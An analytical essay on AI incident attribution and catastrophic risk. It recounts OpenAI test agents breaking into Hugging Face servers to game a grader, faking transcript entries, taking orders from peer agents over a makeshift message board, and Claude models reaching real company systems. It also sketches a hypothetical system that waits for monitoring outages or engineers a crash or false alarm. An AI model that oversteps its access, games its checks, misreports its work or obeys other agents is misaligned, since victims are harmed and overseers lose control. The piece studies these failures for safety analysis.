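Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Stuck agents looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, one of them found that it could leave messages in an internal service that supplied software packages, and asked other agents for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board.

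Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories.

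By then the agents knew a shortcut to the flag. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed an automated grader would fail them for not using the specified weakness. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the grader worked. METR concludes that this was their main motive, ahead of stealing answers.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers, but the two accounts are closer than they sound because many agents wanted both the grader and the answers. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, METR found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully.

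The agents were wrong about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained the flag, so they could have passed by handing it in, and the break-in did not raise their scores.

### Intention, goals and knowledge of harm

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Both reactions make sense because the models had deliberately got past the company's defences without anyone intending them to.

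A lack of intent doesn't rule out fault. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff told the responders they didn't need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Negligence and recklessness are legal terms for conduct that falls between intention and pure accident. The technical reports don't establish whether either applies here.

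The agents intended the break-in, at least in that they chose it as a means to another end. It is less clear that they intended harm. One agent found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and held back, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". But avoiding damage doesn't make the break-in unintended, and for a company with private data, the intrusion is itself a harm.

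The agents were clearly pursuing a goal, although it changed along the way. They were instructed to break into the target through the specified weakness but pursued a passing grade instead. Some then gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated to end its run for an experiment that might reveal more about the grader, but agreed after other agents urged it to.

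OpenAI lists this adoption of other agents' goals as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. In one exchange, an agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization. Hundreds of agents ended up working on an attack that no human had assigned.

The agents also faked entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts METR examined, apparently always as small tests of a way to fool the grader. METR found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, but faking the record of their own actions still distinguishes them from a program that is merely broken.

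METR's evidence, published in August, suggests that the agents could have represented the harm to people, contrary to Fortune's claim in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes asked whether it was ethical. One noted that its task was impossible and continued, "peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part.

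In another case, an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. A second agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security, and the first dropped the idea. So some agents could take account of a real person outside the test, and doing so could change their behaviour, though it rarely did. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

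A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acts. METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search the records. But the agents' behaviour fits their written reasoning, since they asked one another for permission and sometimes obeyed a refusal.

Explaining this behavior doesn't require a claim about sentience. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. Whether or not it felt anything, it could get help there with a task it couldn't do alone, which is enough to explain why it joined.

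### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own security tests. At the end of July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs reviewed, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident.

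The instructions described a simulation with no internet access. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) explains that this was false because third-party testing environments had been set up incorrectly. According to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, Claude found real systems while looking for the hidden information it needed and mistook them for part of the exercise.

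As in the OpenAI case, no human intended the harm, and the system, here Claude, was pursuing a goal. The cases differ in what the system knew. A model that believes every target is fictional doesn't know there is a victim to take into account. It is like an actor who fires a prop gun without knowing that somebody has loaded it, and who means to pull the trigger but not to shoot anyone.

That comparison may not hold for a whole run. Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that each of the three models involved behaved differently once evidence emerged that the targets were real. A run could begin as an honest mistake and become misalignment if the model recognized that evidence and carried on.

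Press and official labels reflect this difficulty. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, calls the case a malfunction caused by misconfiguration. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, writes that the models "broke out" of their environment. "Broke out" suits OpenAI's agents better, because they defeated existing barriers, while Anthropic's tests lacked a barrier that should have been there. Closing the connection might be enough for a model that stays within the exercise as described, but not for one looking for an exit.

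Whether the event was an accident therefore has no single answer in either case. Willison wrote that OpenAI "accidentally exploited" Hugging Face, and "accidentally" is right for OpenAI but would be wrong for the agents. At least early in a run, Claude's action was deliberate but the harm was accidental. Some classifications record human intent and the system's goal separately, which lets them describe the OpenAI case. To describe Anthropic's, they would also need to record what the system believed.

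### An accident used as a weapon

A purposeful system and an accidental failure could both contribute to a larger catastrophe. A system seeking control might set off a market crash or a false nuclear warning because the result would help it.

A small fall in prices can be enough to start a crash. In the earlier example of ten funds with a leverage of five, forced selling turned a 2% fall into a 9.8% fall. A system that had bet on falling prices could cause the first 2%, and the funds' forced selling would cause the rest. Investigators would find ten funds following ordinary rules and might well conclude that nobody was to blame. But the system would have intended the crash, and planning it would have required a good model of how people react. Its intent would not show whether it gave any weight to the suffering the crash caused.

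A false warning could work in a similar way if a machine planted evidence and officers acted on it in good faith. This would weaken the best safeguard against ordinary false alarms, which is to require two independent warning systems to agree. In the earlier illustration, that requirement left 98 real alarms and one false alarm in every million events. If a hostile system also planted matching signals in both warning systems 98 times in the same million events, about half of the confirmed alarms would be false.

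Nuclear war would be a poor means to most goals because it would probably destroy power stations, factories and data centres that the system still needed. A scare that stopped short of war seems more useful to the system, for example if frightened leaders responded by handing more decisions to machines. The agents at Hugging Face showed that current systems will use someone else's infrastructure as a means to a goal, but that is still far short of engineering an international crisis.

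### A failure that removes the restraint

A technical failure could also remove the oversight that was restraining a misaligned system. Suppose the system behaves well because a monitor would catch it otherwise, and then a faulty update disables the monitor. The failure would be an accident, but the harm the system then caused would be purposeful. Neither the failure nor the misalignment would have been enough to cause that harm alone.

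A system's purpose affects how likely its harmful behavior is to coincide with a monitoring outage. If the monitor is down for one hour in every thousand, only about one in a thousand random malfunctions will happen during an outage. A system that can detect outages and waits for one could act during an outage every time.

The Hugging Face case is a partial example. OpenAI had tools to check models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold.

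Those figures come from OpenAI's own retrospective tests. The safeguards were missing because coverage was incomplete, not because they had failed. The agents targeted the grader and nothing stopped them in time, but there is no evidence that they had been waiting for a gap in the safeguards.

### Catastrophe without agency in the machine

In Carlsmith's argument, the AI system has both the planning and the awareness of power. But people already have long-term plans and seek power, so they could supply those parts, and the system would need only the capability.

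An intelligence agency might have a system that is superb at hacking and persuasion but has no aims of its own. The agency's staff could decide whom to attack, when to hide and how to respond to resistance, and the system could carry out each step better than any human. If the staff gained permanent control over everyone else, that would be an existential catastrophe but not an AI takeover, because people would be in charge. Stuxnet, a sophisticated computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a small precedent for this division of labour, since people chose the target and planned the operation.

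The people and the machine together have every property on Carlsmith's list, but the remedies change when some of the agency lies with the people. Police and intelligence services know how to watch groups of people, who have to communicate and acquire resources. One person can also direct only a limited number of systems at once. On the other hand, fixing the machine's goals would not help if it had none, and a perfectly obedient system would be the most useful kind to a would-be dictator.

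Someone might expect this scenario to arrive sooner than a takeover, on the assumption that capable systems are easier to build without planning ability. The events of July 2026 weaken that assumption. OpenAI's agents pursued projects for days, delegated work and recruited volunteers, so the capable systems that people misuse may also be able to plan. Human misuse would still be dangerous, but the system involved could add aims of its own.

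A single case can also combine human misuse and accident. If the agency's staff wanted only to disable a rival's power grid, and the system's attack spread around the world, the damage to the grid would be misuse and the rest of the harm an accident. The system need not have had any internal representation of the people affected.

### A label or a list of steps

The Decoder summarizes questions that METR has proposed for investigating such incidents. They cover which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. An investigator can answer all of them without deciding whether the event was an accident.

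Describing the causal steps has the practical advantage of showing where someone could have intervened. For Hugging Face, OpenAI's account gives roughly these:

| Step | What might have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| Training rewarded some cheating and probing of surrounding systems | Grading how a model completes a task, as well as whether it does |
| Agents with large budgets worked on tasks that no model had solved | Rewarding agents for reporting a broken task or stopping |
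| Staff saw warning signs, but testing went on | Clear rules about who must stop a run |
| A shared service let agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Stricter isolation |
| Agents took instructions from one another | Training them to distrust unauthorized instructions |
| Nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning | Running the existing monitors on internal tests |

A single label would hide most of this, because "accident" draws attention to the isolation and the staff, while "misalignment" draws attention to the training. The list also works for the hypothetical mixed cases, where a regulator would need to fix both the funds' leverage and the system that exploited it.

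However, a list can misleadingly make every step look like a component failure. In early July, after agent activity caused an outage, OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used, revoked their credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. It resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found a different way to communicate and new access to the internet. Repairing the service was a reasonable response to a software flaw, but the agents still had a reason to look for another one.

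The best reason to keep some version of the division is that it helps responders judge whether a system is likely to work around the repair. Knight Capital's faulty program, for example, did not try to resume trading once the firm disabled it. Courts and insurers will also keep asking what people intended, because penalties and payouts depend on it.

Analysts can combine the two approaches by marking each step where a person or system chose actions to reach a goal, and recording what they believed at the time. That would separate OpenAI's agents, which often knew they were outside their task, from a Claude model that still thought its target was fictional.

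Such a description takes time, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could last weeks or months. In the first hours of an incident, responders have to guess whether the system will search for a way around their response. If they treat a simple fault as purposeful, they may shut down more than they need to, while the opposite mistake could leave a capable system running as they repair the last vulnerability it used.

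## How severe and how likely each pathway is judged to be

No AI incident has yet killed large numbers of people, so judgements about how bad each pathway could get rest on arguments, computer models and comparisons with past disasters.

### The worst outcome on each pathway

Many writers argue that an AI takeover could end in human extinction. Two well-known versions of that claim appeared in 2025, in the scenario *AI 2027* and in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, traces both to the older argument about self-improving AI with the wrong goals.

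A takeover could also be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, if people permanently lost control over their future. Recovery could be harder than after a war or a financial crash, because the AI system would have a reason to resist it.

The best-known estimates for nuclear war come from *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022). The paper simulates six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would spread around the world and block sunlight, and models the effect on crops and fisheries. It estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the US and Russia. According to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, 360 million people would die directly in the largest scenario, which involves 4,400 weapons, so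 famine would kill many times more people than the explosions.

Xia and colleagues start from an assumed amount of soot. The dispute over nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities would cause, is mainly about that amount. The smoke has to rise into the stratosphere, or rain will soon wash it out. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war with 100 weapons between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the planet for long. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and others replied that the simulated city contained too little fuel.

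The disagreement could change the death toll by billions. If only a thirtieth of the assumed soot reached the stratosphere after a US-Russian war, that would be 5 million tonnes, as in the smallest of the six scenarios, for which the estimate is 255 million famine deaths. Adding the 360 million direct deaths gives about 615 million instead of more than 5 billion. This rough total leaves out deaths from radiation and the collapse of medical care, but it is still far more than any war has killed.

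Even under the high estimate, more than 2 billion people would survive the war. It would be a global catastrophe, but an existential one only if humanity never recovered.

How much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors depends on how much future generations count. If only people alive today matter, a war that killed 5 billion out of 8 billion would be more than half as bad as extinction. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because extinction also prevents later generations from existing. Someone who rejects that argument has less reason to treat takeover as uniquely severe.

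Financial crashes have done much less damage. In the Great Depression, US output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and unemployment peaked at about a quarter of the workforce. After the 2008 crisis, US unemployment reached 10%. Many people never regained what they had lost, but the economy recovered both times because a crash leaves farmland, factories and knowledge intact.

The greater danger of a crash is what it can lead to. The Depression helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, and the war they started killed tens of millions of people. The philosopher Toby Ord calls something an "existential risk factor" if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. A crash could be a risk factor if it left governments poorer, less trusted and less willing to cooperate just before another emergency.

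### Whether smaller failures could add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) also treats a crash as a contributing cause. It contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which a superintelligent system causes abruptly, with an accumulative one. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

Her distinction differs from the one between takeover and accident. An accidental nuclear war would be abrupt, and a takeover could be slow if people handed over control a little at a time.

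Erosion could matter even if shocks never became more frequent. Suppose a healthy society collapses only under a shock so large that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year. The chance of at least one such shock in a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. If the society becomes so fragile that a 1 in 100 shock is enough, the chance rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The annual probabilities are invented, and the 63% figure holds only if the society never repairs itself.

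Kasirzadeh's main example takes place in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The collapse then goes roughly as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
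2. The blackouts cause financial markets to crash.
3. Economic losses lead to riots, and people's distrust makes it harder to restore order.
4. AI systems make worse errors in the unstable conditions, which disrupts healthcare and communications.
5. Countries are too absorbed in their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
6. Civilization may collapse irreversibly.

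Kasirzadeh calls the cyberattack "orchestrated", so the shock that starts the collapse is deliberate. Much of the earlier erosion is too, because people spread the disinformation and set up the surveillance. Her scenario therefore doesn't quite show that accidental failures alone could add up to an existential catastrophe.

A faulty software update could cause the blackout instead of an attack, since the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 hit computers on several continents within hours. But an accident wouldn't be aimed at the grids whose loss does the most damage, or be repeated while engineers were repairing them. The length of the blackout also matters, and Kasirzadeh doesn't specify it. In the 2003 blackout in the northeastern US and Canada, most customers had power again within about two days.

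The market crash seems the easiest step to interrupt. Exchanges can close, as those in the US did for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Closing them wouldn't replace the income people lost while the power was out, but it would give governments some time.

The riots are more plausible in a society that is already under strain. When New York lost power for about a day in July 1977, during a period of high unemployment and a city budget crisis, looting and arson were widespread. The 2003 blackout caused little disorder there. The two events differed in other ways, but the comparison fits Kasirzadeh's view that a similar shock can do more damage to a weaker society.

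AI errors are the clearest accidents in the sequence, and they come after the collapse has begun. They make it worse without starting it.

Most of the deaths would probably come from the wars. Blackouts and riots could kill many people, but killing billions would almost certainly take something like nuclear war or a pandemic. Kasirzadeh doesn't mention nuclear weapons in the final sequence. Earlier in the scenario, private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, but nobody releases one during the collapse. If the wars did become nuclear, the death toll would depend on which side is right in the same dispute over soot.

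The last step, from worldwide collapse to permanent collapse, is the least convincing. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread around the world, but the world economy was growing again by 2021. A better reason for concern is that after a worldwide collapse there might be no unaffected region to help the others. Even then, recovery would have to fail everywhere and permanently, and the scenario includes no reason why it would.

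Small failures can also make a society stronger, because people respond to them, as regulators did after the Flash Crash. The erosion leads to collapse only if damage builds up faster than people repair it. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but she leaves it to future research to simulate the process and estimate its probability.

She sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, since the argument for takeover also has many uncertain steps. But her scenario better supports a weaker claim she also mentions, that accumulated failures could cause a global catastrophe.

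### What forecasters were asked

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord, a philosopher, gave his own judgement of how likely various risks are to cause an existential catastrophe within a century. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for AI whose goals conflict with human values and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a larger exercise, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together specialists in various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions.

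The superforecasters thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to leave no survivors. Their median estimate of the chance that each would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.1% for AI. For extinction, it was 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. AI specialists were more worried about AI, giving it a 12% chance of causing such a catastrophe and a 3% chance of causing extinction.

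In autumn 2023, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question.

Another version, given to different respondents, asked specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI, which is close to asking about takeover. The median was higher, at 10%, even though losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Naming a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

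Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey because he thought many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he also objected to having to assume, for some questions, that machines would outperform humans. If other sceptics refused for the same reason, the published estimates would be too high.

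Who is asked can affect the answers even more than how the question is worded. Before a public event at Harvard, audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question. By contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers as showing little existential concern. That survey asked researchers what worried them, and a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

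The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer estimates from a survey conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median AI expert gave AI a 10% chance of directly killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid, and a 2% chance if it is slow. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

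The experts disagreed about which disasters to blame on AI. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. One expert could therefore count a nuclear war that began with an AI system's mistaken intelligence report as an AI risk, while another counted it as a nuclear risk.

The same survey also covered much smaller disasters, defined as those that kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of AI causing one by 2050. Respondents most often expected such a disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. These answers come closest to comparing the pathways, and accidents rank near the top, but they concern disasters far smaller than a global catastrophe.

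In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked national security practitioners a different set of questions. Between 30 April and 15 July, they surveyed 111 people in the US, most of whom had worked in government. They recruited through professional networks and warn that the sample may include too many people who already considered AI important. The break-in at Hugging Face became public only after the survey closed.

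According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 33% of respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. As the institute reports it, the question could cover anything from one escaped system to a full takeover. 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million or more people by 2050.

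The survey also asked 42 specialists in nuclear and related weapons to rank AI's risks to nuclear systems. Of these, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and 62% put automation bias under time pressure in theirs. The rankings don't measure how likely either risk is to start a war.

In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the estimates covered the five years to 2030, and a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or "civilizational-scale intangible impacts". A market crash could therefore count as a catastrophe even if nobody died, since the Flash Crash briefly erased about $1 trillion.

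| Disaster | Respondents | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050 | 62% |
| An AI risk causes over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or vast intangible harm | Experts, published in 2026 (MIT) | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| AI causes at least 10 million deaths | US security practitioners, 2026 (Institute for Security and Technology) | 2050 | 40% of respondents said at least 5% |
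| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2100 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | None | 5% |
| Misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | About 2120 | 10% |

Ord's estimate is the only one in the table specifically about misaligned AI. The others also include misuse or accidents, and none gives a separate figure for a nuclear war or financial crash caused by AI. Most of MIT's 24 risks are kinds of cause, such as cyberattacks and weapons development, so the same war could fall under several of them.

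A rough estimate of the chance of AI-caused nuclear war depends on what share of nuclear wars would not have happened without AI. If that share were one in ten, the superforecasters' 4% estimate for nuclear catastrophe would imply a 0.4% chance of one caused by AI. The one in ten is only a placeholder, because none of these surveys included a question about it.

Questions about deaths also miss a takeover that leaves people alive. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, it defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. That definition excludes a world in which AI rules over billions of comfortable people. Even with an agreed definition, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.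 When informed people disagree this much, a median estimate can depend mostly on whom the organizers invited.

### Whether takeover talk is a distraction

Some critics object to this attention to takeover even if the risk is real. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords also said that apocalyptic concerns are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

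Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the US. The second, in May, had 3,000 split equally between the US and the UK, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the US. Participants read five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Participants then rated different outcomes of AI.

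Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, the rated impact of those harms dropped by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests, and there was no such drop in the third. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

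Given these results, a few alarming headlines are unlikely to displace people's other worries. In a University of Zurich account, Hoes says more cautiously that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

The immediate harms in the study were problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses, so the experiments can't show whether talk of takeover reduces concern about false missile warnings or market crashes. They also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, whereas politicians and journalists may hear about extinction for years.

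Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilized the public for long, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about nearer harms. If so, messages about extinction may be too weak to crowd out much public concern, though they could still strongly influence a few officials and donors.

Attention to AI takeover can also draw resources away from other risks, which opinion surveys don't measure. A newspaper has limited space, a parliamentary committee has limited time, and a grant for research on deceptive AI can't also pay for a review of nuclear warning software. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they supported AI policies, but did not study what governments or funders did. To find out whether resources were diverted, researchers would have to follow budgets, staff and legislation over time, and estimate what would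 have happened without the talk of takeover.
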